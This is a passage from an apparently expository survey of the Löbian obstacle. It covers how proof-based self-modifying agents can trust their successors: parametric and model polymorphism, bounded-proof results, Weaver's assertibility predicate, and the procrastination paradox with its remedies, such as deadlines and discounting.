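The condition κ > 0 and the replacement of κ with κ − 1 keep Löb's theorem from making Tκ inconsistent. To apply the theorem to 0 = 1, we would need to prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", but the axiom gives us this only if κ > 0. We could try moving that condition into the sentence, so that φ becomes "if κ > 0, then 0 = 1". Löb's theorem would then require a proof of "if φ is provable, then φ". Because the axiom replaces κ with κ − 1, it gives only the weaker statement "if φ is provable, then if κ > 1, then 0 = 1". Moving κ > 1 into the sentence would only raise the condition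 to κ > 2.

The axioms of Tκ are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the added axioms are trivially true. Now suppose all the axioms are true when κ is 5. Then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is 5. When κ is 6, the added axioms are true if everything Tκ proves is true with κ − 1, or 5, in place of κ, which we have just shown. So the axioms are true when κ is 6, and the same step takes us from any number to the next. Tκ therefore has no false theorems about the whole numbers, unlike Herreshoff's theories.

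To use Tκ, an agent must aim for safety over κ steps. Suppose version 1 of the heating program is running at noon and considers installing version 2, which would take over at 1 p.m. Version 2 will do something new only if it finds a proof in Tκ that this will keep the pipes from freezing for κ hours from 1 p.m. If it finds no such proof, it leaves the boiler on for good, which we can assume is safe. Version 1 needs a proof that the pipes will not freeze for κ hours from noon:

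1. If version 2 does something new, then Tκ proves that the pipes will not freeze for κ hours from 1 p.m. Version 1 can read this off version 2's code.
2. If κ > 0, the pipes will therefore not freeze for κ − 1 hours from 1 p.m. This is where version 1 uses the added axiom.
3. The pipes will not freeze between noon and 1 p.m., because the boiler is on.
4. Adding that hour to the κ − 1 hours that follow it, the pipes will not freeze for κ hours from noon.
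5. If κ = 0, there are no hours to cover, so there is nothing to prove.

Version 1 reaches its conclusion without knowing κ or predicting what version 2 will do. At 1 p.m., version 2 considers installing version 3, which would take over at 2 p.m. Version 2 can repeat the argument with every time moved one hour later and conclude that the pipes will not freeze for κ hours from 1 p.m. This is the kind of proof version 2 requires before it acts, and it uses the same theory as version 1's proof. Version 3 can do the same at 2 p.m.

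From outside, we can set κ to 3 and see what these proofs cover. Version 1 has proved that the pipes are safe from noon to 3 p.m. It relied on version 2's proof, which has κ − 1 in place of κ and covers 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. That proof relied in turn on version 3's, which covers 2 p.m. to 3 p.m. A fourth version would have no hours left to cover. If we set κ to a million instead, the same proofs cover a million hours. We know that Tκ is true for every κ, so the pipes will never freeze, provided that the agents' other axioms describe the hardware correctly.

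The agents can't draw that last conclusion. In ordinary mathematics, if we prove something about an arbitrary number k, we may conclude that it is true for every number. This works only if we have assumed nothing special about k, but Tκ includes assumptions about κ. Tκ cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0, because its axioms are also true when κ is 0.

For sentences that don't mention κ, Tκ is no stronger than PA. If we add the axiom κ = 0, every trust axiom becomes trivial, so any theorem that doesn't mention κ must follow from PA alone. For example, Tκ can prove "if κ > 0, then every Goodstein sequence reaches 0", but it can't prove Goodstein's theorem itself. Parametric polymorphism gives an endless chain of agents with no loss of strength, but it doesn't give coherent beliefs about all numbers.

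### Replacing κ with a claim about sets

It's hard to say what κ would mean to an agent. *Model polymorphism*, a later version of the idea, replaces κ with a claim about models. Everything a theory proves is true in any model of that theory, so an agent that assumes a suitable model exists can conclude that a provable sentence is true in that model. If the sentence means the same thing inside the model as outside it, the agent can also conclude that the sentence is true.

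In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) carried out this reasoning in HOL4, a program that helps people construct formal proofs and checks each step. HOL stands for higher-order logic, a logic for stating general claims about objects and about functions and sets of objects. They proved their theorems in *outer HOL*, and the theorems were about *inner HOL*, a description of the same logic. In terms of agents, the parent reasons in outer HOL about proofs that a successor will find in inner HOL.

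Fallenstein and Kumar first wanted a theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". Kumar and others had already proved in HOL4 that everything inner HOL proves is true in all its models. They still had to make sure that φ means the same thing in the model as it does outside. To do this, Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes a statement and builds a model for it piece by piece, so that each symbol inside the model corresponds to its meaning in outer HOL. For example, the inner symbol for "the next number" has to stand for a copy of the function that adds 1. The program then produces a formal proof that the statement is true in the model exactly when it is true outside. The program is about 1,800 lines of code, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

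By Gödel's second theorem, HOL cannot prove that inner HOL has a model unless HOL is inconsistent, so proving this requires an extra axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an uncountable size of infinity that cannot be reached from smaller sets, either by collecting all the subsets of one or by taking the union of fewer than that many of them. A set of this size is large enough to build a model of set theory, and from that a model of HOL. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Kumar had already shown how to get from a model of set theory to a model of HOL, and that he and Fallenstein then derived the model of set theory from a simpler axiom. Set theorists had already studied this axiom at length, which gives us better reason to believe it than one made up for the purpose.

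The resulting theorem can be used only once, because outer HOL assumes that an inaccessible cardinal exists and the proofs in inner HOL may not. If outer HOL assumes two such cardinals, inner HOL may assume one. In general, a parent must assume n + 1 inaccessible cardinals for its successor to assume n, so the number falls with each successor, as the index does in the hierarchy T+α.

Model polymorphism gets round this by leaving the number as a variable, t. Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If every new version had to keep the old replacement mechanism, it would be enough to verify that mechanism once. They wanted to allow updates that change the mechanism as well. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before, with room for HOL's basic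 objects below them. The system installs a new version only if it has a proof in inner HOL of the following:

For every t, if L(t), then the new version and any later versions it permits are safe for t updates.

Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem then lets us prove in outer HOL that, for every t, L(t + 1) implies that the new version is safe for t updates. If the original system behaves safely until its first replacement, and every version it can install is safe for t updates, then the original system is safe for t + 1 updates. So L(t + 1) implies that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates. This result has the same form as what the original system requires of a new version, so a new version with an equally general replacement mechanism can pass the test. The extra update makes up for the increase from t to t + 1 in the assumption, just as the hour from noon to 1 p.m. in the heating program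 made up for the hour lost in replacing κ with κ − 1.

We still have to assume L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that HOL has a model in which this is true if we add to ZFC the assumption that a *Mahlo cardinal* exists. Such a cardinal is inaccessible and has as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. This is a much stronger assumption, although set theorists use it fairly often. Our confidence that a file won't be overwritten then depends partly on the existence of very large infinite sets.

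Fallenstein and Kumar used HOL4 to check the theorem that leads from proofs in inner HOL to truths in outer HOL, including the version with the variable t, and to check that an inaccessible cardinal provides a model of set theory. In their examples, "safe" is a placeholder for any relation between two things, and the simplest case they suggest is that one number is not the next number after another. Their work verifies the logic that a self-replacing system would need. They left a working system to future work, so somebody would still have to write one and prove that it meets the conditions.

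Fallenstein and Kumar compare their approach with Milawa, an existing theorem prover that can replace its entire proof checker. Milawa accepts a new checker only with a proof that everything the new checker can prove was already provable with the old one. This rule guarantees that an upgrade adds no new errors, but it also means that the new checker can only find proofs faster or write them more briefly. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could allow a new checker that proves more than the old one, provided that the new checker is proved sound.

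### Other reasoners and one's own future

All of these constructions concern a parent that hands over to a successor, and they help much less with reflective and naturalistic trust. Suppose an agent uses Herreshoff's T₀, and a computer has proved in T₀ that a bridge can carry a truck. The agent's theory contains the soundness schema for T₁, not for T₀, so it cannot conclude from the existence of the proof that the bridge will hold. It would have to read the proof itself or ask for one in a higher-numbered theory. If two agents both use T₀, neither can accept a statement just because the other has proved it. The agent has the same problem with its own future proofs, unless it moves to a higher-numbered theory every time it wants to rely on its later self.

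With parametric polymorphism, the agent learns from the computer only that the bridge will hold if κ > 0, and it cannot prove that κ > 0. If the computer got its information from a second computer in the same way, the agent learns only that the bridge will hold if κ > 1. In the heating example, each handover also used up an hour, which offset the reduction in κ, but nothing offsets it in the bridge example. Model polymorphism has the same problem, because the recipient of a report has to assume one more inaccessible cardinal than the sender.

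Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard their solutions as technical, not fundamental. The solutions show that Löb's theorem does not rule out an endless chain of proof-based agents, which was far from obvious beforehand. However, they don't give an agent a good reason to hold the beliefs that make the chain work. A person who considers PA sound does not normally conclude that ZF is inconsistent, or make every prediction conditional on an unknown number. If they hear that someone has found a valid proof in PA, they believe the result.

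## Does a weaker logic or a narrower goal avoid the obstacle?

The chains of Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Fallenstein keep ordinary logic and change the axioms about the next theory. Other researchers have tried to remove something that Löb's theorem needs, or to reduce what the parent must prove. The proof of the theorem uses self-referential sentences and three rules. The recording rule says that if T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable in T. The inner recording rule says that T proves that the recording rule holds. The combining rule says that T proves that a proof of A and a proof of "if A, then B" can be joined into a proof of B.

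Ahrenbach uses these four conditions as a checklist for any logic of proof, knowledge or belief. The proof of Löb's theorem also relies on ordinary inference. The theorem is an obstacle only for an agent that wants the whole soundness schema for its own theory, so an agent that can manage with less may not need to change its logic.

### Goals that only forbid something

The heating program's goal is that the pipes never freeze. This is a *safety goal*, meaning that nothing bad may ever happen and that a finite calculation can settle whether something bad happens at a given time. For simplicity, suppose that T describes the boiler, the pipes and the weather exactly, so we can use it to calculate the state of the pipes at any hour.

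As before, the successor leaves the boiler on unless it finds a proof that a new action is safe, but the proof is now in T and must show that the pipes will never freeze. If the parent can prove that T is consistent, it can approve the successor as follows:

1. Suppose the successor takes some action a, and the pipes freeze at hour n.
2. A finite calculation confirms both events, so T proves that the successor takes a and that the pipes freeze at hour n.
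3. By the successor's code, T also proves that if the successor takes a, the pipes never freeze.
4. T therefore proves a contradiction, which is impossible if T is consistent.
5. So whatever the successor does, the pipes never freeze.

The parent also needs the consistency of T. Suppose a successor has a single lever, which opens the windows and freezes the pipes at once. It searches through all proofs in T and pulls the lever if it finds a proof that doing so is safe. If T is inconsistent, T proves everything, so the successor finds such a proof and pulls the lever. A parent that can prove that this successor never freezes the pipes can therefore prove that T is consistent. The parent might approve some other successor without proving consistency, for example one whose levers are all harmless. But to approve every successor of this design, it must prove that T is consistent, and that is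 enough.

For a safety goal, the parent therefore needs to know only that its successor's theory T is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, a parent that reasons in T or a weaker theory cannot prove this.

The reduction still helps, because each theory in the sequence by Fallenstein and Christiano proves only that the next is consistent, and that is enough for safety goals. This kind of trust also carries over from one generation to the next. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) gives a short argument that if a theory R proves that S is consistent, and S proves that T is consistent, then R proves that T is consistent. Reasoning in R, suppose T were inconsistent. Then S would prove that T is inconsistent, because the proof of the contradiction can be verified in S. But S also proves that T is consistent, so S would be inconsistent, which contradicts R's proof that S is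 consistent.

The agent gives up any goal that something should happen eventually, without a deadline, such as starting a search that succeeds. A deadline removes the difficulty because a finite calculation can then show whether the agent has failed.

### Proofs of limited length

T cannot prove its own consistency, but for any particular n it can prove that no proof of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. It could do this by checking every string of up to n symbols, but that takes a proof of exponential length. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether much shorter proofs exist. Pudlák showed that for many theories, including Peano arithmetic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, there are proofs whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of n. T cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, and a proof of n symbols contains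 only such sentences. The shorter proof uses this definition to show that the axioms are true, that each inference preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true.

Friedman showed that these proofs need at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. The argument adapts Gödel's, using the sentence "this sentence has no proof in T of n symbols or fewer". The sentence is true, so any proof of it has more than n symbols. T can derive it quickly from the claim that T has no short contradictions, so a proof of that claim cannot be very short. For proof systems with a rule for naming an object once its existence is proved, Pudlák narrowed the length of the shortest proof to between a constant multiple of n/(log n)² and a constant multiple of n.

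Gödel's second theorem follows from the lower bound on proof length, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If T proved in general that it is consistent, we could substitute any n into that proof, adding only about log n symbols to write n in digits. For large n, the resulting proof would be shorter than the lower bound allows.

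These results let a parent approve a successor with the same theory if the successor accepts only proofs up to some length. The parent repeats the argument about the pipes, but now the contradiction in line 4 must be short enough for the parent to have ruled it out. That contradiction includes the calculation that shows the pipes freezing, and the calculation gets longer the later they freeze. So the guarantee covers only a limited period, and extending it requires a longer proof.

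Successive agents in such a chain keep the same mathematics, but their limits on proof length may shrink. Suppose that to approve a successor, an agent needs a proof ten times as long as the successor's limit. An agent limited to a trillion symbols can then approve one limited to 100 billion, and after twelve handovers the limit is a single symbol. Pudlák's bounds don't settle whether the limits have to fall, because the lower bound would allow an approval proof shorter than the proofs it covers.

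The successor's theory can even be slightly stronger than the parent's. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) adds to PA a "slow" consistency statement, which is weaker than the claim that PA is consistent but still unprovable in PA. For each n, PA can prove that this stronger theory has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols, and the length of PA's proof is polynomial in n. Pudlák conjectures that PA has no such short proofs if we add the full consistency claim instead. Proving a conjecture of this kind would be hard, since it would also show that P ≠ NP.

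### Löb's theorem for bounded proofs

The parent needs a separate proof for each length limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that rules out a single argument for all limits. All four items on the checklist still hold when we count symbols, but two of the rules now include the length of the resulting proof. Joining a proof of a symbols to one of b symbols gives a proof of about a + b + c symbols, where c is a constant. If a sentence has a proof of k symbols, T can prove in E(k) symbols that such a proof exists, where E depends on how the system encodes proofs.

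Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows faster than E applied to any multiple of log k. Critch's theorem is that if T proves

for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k),

then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For practical theorem provers, Critch estimates that E(k) is roughly proportional to k, so any limit that grows faster than log k meets the condition. If p(k) is "0 = 1" for every k, the theorem shows that a consistent T cannot prove, once and for all, that it has no contradiction within any of these limits.

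Critch applied the theorem to two programs that play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each program, called FairBot, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. For large enough k, the two FairBots cooperate, although it seems that each would wait for the other until both searches run out. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer wrong. To prove the result, let p(k) be "the two FairBots cooperate". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs find one and cooperate. T proves this conditional, which is the premise of the theorem, so p(k) holds for large enough k.

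The FairBots benefit from Löb's theorem because a proof that they will cooperate causes them to cooperate. But a proof that 3 and 5 are the right numbers for the registers would not make those numbers right. A parent that proved the same premise about a successor's actions would have shown that T proves falsehoods.

### Acting on what is assertible

The chains in the previous section are little help to an agent that wants to use another reasoner's results, such as a computer's proof that a bridge can carry a truck. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* discusses a simple rule for such cases, suggested by the mathematician Nik Weaver. The agent may act if it has proved in PA that the action is safe, or that its safety is provable, or that it is provable that its safety is provable, and so on. The agent can therefore send the truck across once it has proved that the crossing is provably safe. The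 rule adds no risk if PA is sound, because PA then proves φ whenever it proves □φ.

The agent still has to know how many layers of "it is provable that" to put in front of the claim. If the computer follows the same rule and displays only its conclusion, the agent knows that some number of layers is right but not which number, so it cannot act. The post defends this restriction with a story about a mathematician who accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor accepted it. The advisor accepted it because an earlier advisor did, and so on through an infinite past. Everyone has checked that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. If each person must report a number higher than the one they relied on, the chain cannot go back forever, because someone who reports 1,585 is at most 1,585 steps from a person who proved the theorem directly.

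Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives two further cases that the simple rule does not cover. An agent may prove that φ(n) is provable for every n without being able to prove "for every n, φ(n)". It may also prove "either φ, or φ is provable" without knowing which. To handle these cases, Weaver adds a predicate to arithmetic, *assertible*, which applies to a sentence when there is a perfect rational justification for it. One axiom is that if φ, then φ is assertible. Another is that if φ(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible. Weaver includes no axiom for inferring φ from "φ is assertible", and does not assume the law of excluded middle, that either a sentence or its negation holds, for sentences about assertibility.

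The converse of the first axiom, that whatever is assertible is true, has to be dropped. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by the first axiom L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. If whatever is assertible is true, it follows that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so we have a contradiction. Excluded middle causes a similar problem, because with it the theory could prove that a contradiction is assertible.

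Weaver also adds an axiom that the theory's main axioms are all assertible. The theory then proves that all its theorems are assertible, by an argument that goes through an arbitrary proof line by line. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the conclusion is only "φ is assertible", whereas the soundness schema would give φ itself. Weaver makes the weaker conclusion useful by letting an agent that learns φ is assertible do anything it is allowed to do on learning φ. The agent can then drive the truck across the bridge, and it can act in both of the cases that the simple rule missed. If the original arithmetic is sound, the extended theory never proves a false arithmetical sentence and never proves that one is assertible.

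This works much less well when the successor acts. Suppose A0 acts only on a proof that its action achieves the goal G. A1 can infer that G will be assertible, but A1's standard requires a proof of G itself. Weaver's answer is to lower every agent's standard by putting some layers of "it is assertible that" in front of G. A1's argument always adds one layer, so if A0's standard has five, A1's must have six. Each successor has one fewer layer than its parent, and the chain ends when none are left.

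For an endless chain, Weaver gives each generation an unspecified number of layers, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with each number one greater than the next. Adding these equations creates no contradiction because any finite group of them has a solution in whole numbers. The full set has no such solution, since whole numbers cannot decrease forever. Weaver accepts that the construction is nonstandard and thinks this is probably unavoidable. He also assumes, without proof, that the theorem about false sentences carries over to it. His more modest proposal is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean that it cannot change some parts of its code, which gives up much of the purpose of self-modification.

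### Belief without introspection

Ahrenbach's two logics drop the inner recording rule, so an agent can believe φ without believing that it believes φ, and can know φ without knowing that it knows φ. Whatever the agent knows is still true, and it never believes a contradiction. In the first logic, an agent that believes φ cannot also believe that it doesn't know φ. The second logic has a weaker condition, under which an agent that believes φ cannot know that it doesn't know φ.

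Without the inner recording rule, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails. But Ahrenbach wants these agents to reason about self-referential sentences, and for knowledge a shorter argument leads to a contradiction. Let δ be the sentence "the agent does not know δ".

1. If the agent knows δ, then δ is true, so the agent does not know δ.
2. The agent therefore does not know δ.
3. This is exactly δ, so the logic proves δ.
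4. By the recording rule, the agent knows δ, which contradicts line 2.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this argument, the paradox of the knower, in 1960. It uses neither the combining rule nor the inner recording rule, so removing the inner recording rule does not block it. Ahrenbach's proof that the logics are safe covers only belief and shows only that Löb's theorem does not follow.

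This contradiction does not arise for belief alone, because the logics allow false beliefs. But a variant of the argument shows that the agent cannot believe, as a general principle, that its beliefs are true. If a parent and its successor form beliefs in the same way, the parent needs that principle, so it still has no general reason to trust the successor.

### Weaker arithmetic and tolerated contradictions

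The logician Dan Willard studied theories of arithmetic that can prove their own consistency. As *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) describes, these theories treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers, "x times y is z", and do not assume that every two numbers have a product. Their proofs are *semantic tableaux*, which start from the negation of a claim and split it into simpler cases until each case contains a contradiction. Such a theory can include its own consistency as an axiom and still be consistent.

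The combining rule fails here. Tableaux have no step that derives B from A and A → B, and rewriting a proof to avoid such steps can make it enormously longer. Also, if we write proofs as binary numbers, joining two proofs roughly multiplies their codes, so a theory without general multiplication cannot show that two proofs can always be joined.

These theories can prove their own consistency, which is all that a parent with a safety goal needs, but they restrict the kind of step that line 4 of the argument about the pipes uses to join the successor's proof to a calculation. They also cannot be strengthened much without losing self-verification. Willard extended the tableau version of Gödel's theorem almost to Robinson's arithmetic, a very weak theory in which every two numbers have a product. The 2020 paper shows that self-verification also fails if tableaux treat excluded middle as a logical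 axiom. An agent confined to one of these self-verifying theories could not prove that an ordinary multiplication routine always returns an answer.

A last proposal keeps the soundness schema and changes the rules of inference. In a *paraconsistent* logic, a sentence can be both true and false, and a contradiction does not imply everything. A theory can then contain the soundness schema for its own proofs without proving every sentence. In the best-known example, Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, "if A, then B" means "not A, or B". When A is both true and false, "if A, then B" is true for any B, so B does not follow from A and "if A, then B". But an agent needs that inference to get from "φ is provable" and □φ → φ to φ. A stronger "if" can restore the inference, but Curry's paradox returns if the new "if" also lets us drop a repeated condition, as A1 did in line 4 of its argument about the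 registers. The agent may also prove both that an action achieves its goal and that it does not. Its designers would want it to act only on goals it can *consistently* achieve, but "consistently" is hard to express in a logic that tolerates contradictions.

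## Can an agent trust its successors too much?

The methods in the last two sections try to give a parent more trust in its successor. But an agent that trusts its successors a great deal can put off a task forever, because each version relies on a later one to do it. Yudkowsky wrote about this *procrastination paradox* in 2013. Because of it, we can't judge a solution to the Löbian obstacle only by how many successors it lets an agent approve.

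### A button that nobody presses

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step, so in effect it leaves the task to an identical successor. We can call the agent at step 0 "agent 0", its successor "agent 1", and so on without end.

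Each agent contains a *suggester*, a clever program that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action, with a proof in T that it is at least as good as a fixed default. The agent takes the proposed action if a simple checker finds the proof valid, and takes the default otherwise. If T is sound, the agent never does worse than its default. In this example the default is to press the button, so the design looks safe.

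The outcome is worth 1 if any agent ever presses the button and 0 if none does. Pressing is therefore worth 1, and to justify waiting, agent 0 needs a proof that some later agent will press. Suppose that T, which all the agents share, contains its own soundness schema. Agent 0's suggester can then offer this argument:

1. Agent 1 will either press the button or wait.
2. If agent 1 waits, its checker has accepted a proof in T that some agent after agent 1 will press. This follows from the code.
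3. If T proves that some agent after agent 1 will press, then some agent after agent 1 will press. **This step needs the soundness schema.**
4. So whatever agent 1 does, some agent after agent 0 will press.
5. Waiting is therefore worth 1, the same as pressing.

The checker accepts the proof, and agent 0 waits. At the next step, agent 1's suggester offers the same proof with every number increased by 1, so agent 1 waits too. Every later agent does the same, so the button is never pressed and the outcome is worth 0.

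Fallenstein and Soares point out that the argument applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, even if the agent doesn't use formal proofs. A system that replaces proofs with probabilities has almost the same problem, so the difficulty isn't limited to theories that contain their own soundness schema, which are inconsistent anyway.

### Trust with nothing underneath it

Each agent is right to wait only if some later agent will press the button. If agent 50 were going to press it, agents 0 to 49 would all be right to wait, but the argument doesn't establish that any agent will. Agent 0 relies on agent 1's proof, which relies on agent 2's, and so on forever, without reaching an agent who presses it. The story about the theorem that advisors had passed down through an infinite past had the same flaw, except that its chain had no beginning rather than no end.

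The fault also shows up in Fallenstein and Soares's definition of the value of waiting as the value of whatever the same agent does at the next step. If the agent waits again at the next step, the definition only sets the value of waiting equal to itself, which holds whether that value is 0 or 1. The facts about the button make it 0, but the soundness schema lets the agent conclude that it is 1.

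We can call trust in a chain of agents *grounded* if each agent's reliance on later agents ends, after finitely many steps, with an agent that does the task itself. An outside observer can quickly see that the trust in the button example is not grounded, because all the agents have the same code and face the same situation, so if one waits, they all do.

### Consistent theories that still fail

The agents can fail in the same way even if their theories are consistent. Let agent 0 reason in T₀, agent 1 in T₁, and so on, where each theory contains the soundness schema for the next, as Herreshoff's theories do. In the argument above, line 2 now refers to a proof in T₁, and line 3 uses T₀'s schema for T₁. T₀ therefore proves that some agent after agent 0 will press. Since T₁ has the schema for T₂, agent 1 can reason in the same way, and nobody ever presses.

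T₀ has then proved something false. The same argument works for every such sequence that is definable in arithmetic, and agents that compute their successors' theories always produce one. This is the intuition behind what Yudkowsky reported and named the Procrastination Theorem, which says that such theories have only nonstandard models.

T₀ can be consistent even though it proves that some agent presses and also proves, for each particular step, that the agent at that step waits. It can prove each case of waiting because this takes only a finite calculation. These theorems never produce a contradiction, because any single proof in T₀ has finite length and can rule out only finitely many steps one by one. After a proof has ruled out a million steps, the press could still come later. Logicians call a theory *ω-inconsistent* when it has this defect of proving that a case exists while also ruling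 out each particular case.

Such a theory describes a nonstandard model, in which an agent presses the button at some step c that comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary numbers. The agents at steps c − 1 and c − 2 are right to wait for that agent. But c is infinitely many steps away from every ordinary number, so counting up from 0 never reaches it.

Agents using Herreshoff's theories expect the button to be pressed at the first step whose number encodes a contradiction in ZF. An agent at that step would have only PA to reason in and could not justify waiting. If ZF is consistent, no such step exists.

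Agents whose theories are all sound can't fail in this way. An agent waits only if its theory proves that a later agent will press, so if every agent waited, each theory would have proved something false. If all the agents reason in ZFC, with no soundness schema, line 3 fails, the suggester has no proof to offer, and agent 0 presses. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox.

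### Does the paradox need an infinite future?

The example matters for real machines, even though none runs forever, because the agents act on the future that their theory T describes. Suppose T describes an endless future, but the hardware will fail after ten million steps. The agents will wait ten million times, and then the machine will stop with the button unpressed. If T instead includes a risk of breakdown at each step, waiting is worth less than 1, and a sound T cannot prove that waiting is as good as pressing. The designers can therefore avoid this particular failure by describing the machine's lifetime accurately.

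Some other forms of endless delay don't involve trust. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step, but the agent gives up a fixed amount of utility per step to maintain it. Suppose the reservoir starts at 10 and the agent gives up 1 per step. The agent gets 10 if it empties the reservoir at once, 20 − 1 = 19 if it waits one step, and 40 − 2 = 38 if it waits two. Waiting one more step is always better, so an agent that expects an infinite future never empties the reservoir and loses 1 at every step.

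This agent can predict its later behaviour perfectly and still have a problem, because there is no best step at which to stop. In the button example, every step is equally good and the task is easy, but the agents fail because of what they believe about one another.

### Setting a deadline

The simplest remedy is to change the goal so that some agent must press the button by step 100. Agent 100 can then prove that waiting is worth 0, so it presses. Agent 99 can wait if it trusts agent 100, agent 98 can wait if it trusts agent 99, and so on back to agent 0. The chain of trust now ends with agent 100, which presses without relying on a successor.

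With a deadline, each agent also needs to know only that the next theory is consistent. The sequence Fallenstein and Christiano constructed provides this knowledge.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the deadline, which is difficult for a task such as proving an open conjecture, where nobody knows how long the work should take. An early deadline may force the agents to act before they are ready, while a late one may let them do nothing for a century, since pressing the button at the last moment is worth as much as pressing it today. A hardware fault that the designers forgot to include in T could ruin the outcome in the meantime.

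### Discounting later success

Another remedy is to discount later presses. Suppose the value of a press halves at every step, from 1 now to 0.5 at the next step and 0.25 after that. Waiting is then worth at most 0.5, so agent 0 presses. The agent should still wait if the delay raises the value by more than the discount lowers it. For example, if pressing now were worth only 0.3, but one step of preparation would raise the undiscounted value to 1, waiting one step would give 0.5 and the agent should wait.

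Fallenstein and Soares work out how an agent can reason about discounted goals in general. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step t, and multiplies it by a weight γ_t. The weights have a finite sum. To take a new action in place of the default, the agent must prove that the new action's total of weighted rewards is at least as large as the default's. Both totals cover an infinite future, so it is not obvious that a finite calculation could reveal a mistake. But the claim is equivalent to the following one:

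For all N and M, the new action's total weighted reward up to step N, plus all the weight remaining after step N, is at least the default's total weighted reward up to step M.

The remaining weight is the most that the new action could earn after step N. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, so if the new action is worse, some choice of N and M will show it.

In the button example, let the weights be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, with a reward of 1 at the step when somebody presses. Pressing now, the default, earns 1 at step 0. If nobody ever presses, the rewards up to step 1 are 0, and the remaining weight is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. This is less than 1, so endless waiting fails the test at N = 1.

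If the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable rational numbers, we can check each case of the claim by a finite calculation. An agent in Fallenstein's sequence can then trust its successor's proofs of such claims. Fallenstein and Soares state that this lets the agents justify an indefinite series of rewrites, but they omit the details of the proof.

The method requires limited rewards. If weights fall by 10 percent at each step but a reservoir doubles, its discounted value still grows by 80 percent per step, and the agent has the same reason as before to wait. A discount also makes the agent neglect the distant future. At 0.1 percent per day, a benefit ten years away counts for about 2.6 percent as much as the same benefit today. To any such agent, a good outcome that lasts for some finite time is almost as valuable as one that lasts forever. People may not want to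 give an agent that goal.

### Goals that fail at a definite time

Deadlines and discounts both work because they replace "somebody presses eventually" with a goal that can fail only at a point we can identify by calculation. Safety goals already have this property, including keeping the pipes from freezing and Fallenstein and Soares's example that an AI must not destroy the world.

The original button goal lacks this property because at every step somebody might still press the button later. A requirement that a computer eventually answer every request also lacks it, unless we add a time limit. An agent can often satisfy goals that have the property by doing nothing, so an agent that should also achieve something needs a task with a deadline, a discounted reward, or a default action that already achieves the aim.

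### Trust that runs out

We can also leave the goal open-ended and limit the trust. Suppose agent 0 reasons in T+7, agent 1 in T+6, and so on down to agent 7, which reasons in T. Agent 0 has the soundness schema for T+6, so it can justify waiting. The next six agents can do the same. Agent 7 has no such schema for any successor, so it presses.

This works because the labels follow a *well-founded* order, in which no sequence can keep decreasing forever. Starting from T+ω sets no limit on the delay in advance, but the delay is still finite. Unfortunately, the number of useful rewrites is also finite.

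Parametric polymorphism avoids this limit for goals such as keeping the pipes safe for κ hours, and it doesn't lead to endless waiting. In the button example, an agent can conclude from line 3 only that if κ > 0, some later agent will press the button. Because the agent can't prove that κ > 0, it can't justify waiting, so it presses the button itself.

Decreasing labels don't ground an agent's trust in its successors if the labels can decrease forever. In Weaver's construction for endless chains, the number of layers of "it is assertible that" falls with each generation, but no agent ever reaches the point where it has no layers left and must do the task itself.

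### Strong enough and grounded enough

Too little trust can also make an agent wait, as Fallenstein and Soares show with the Gödel machine. By default, the machine stays as it is and keeps searching. Before it rewrites itself, it must prove that the rewrite is strictly better than this default. But if its axioms were inconsistent, the machine might later accept any rewrite at all, including, by luck, the best possible one. It can't prove that its axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that waiting leads to the best possible result. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is better than waiting.

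Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox. The trust must therefore be strong enough for a parent to approve a successor whose mathematics is as strong as its own, but grounded enough that the agents can't all leave a task to their successors.

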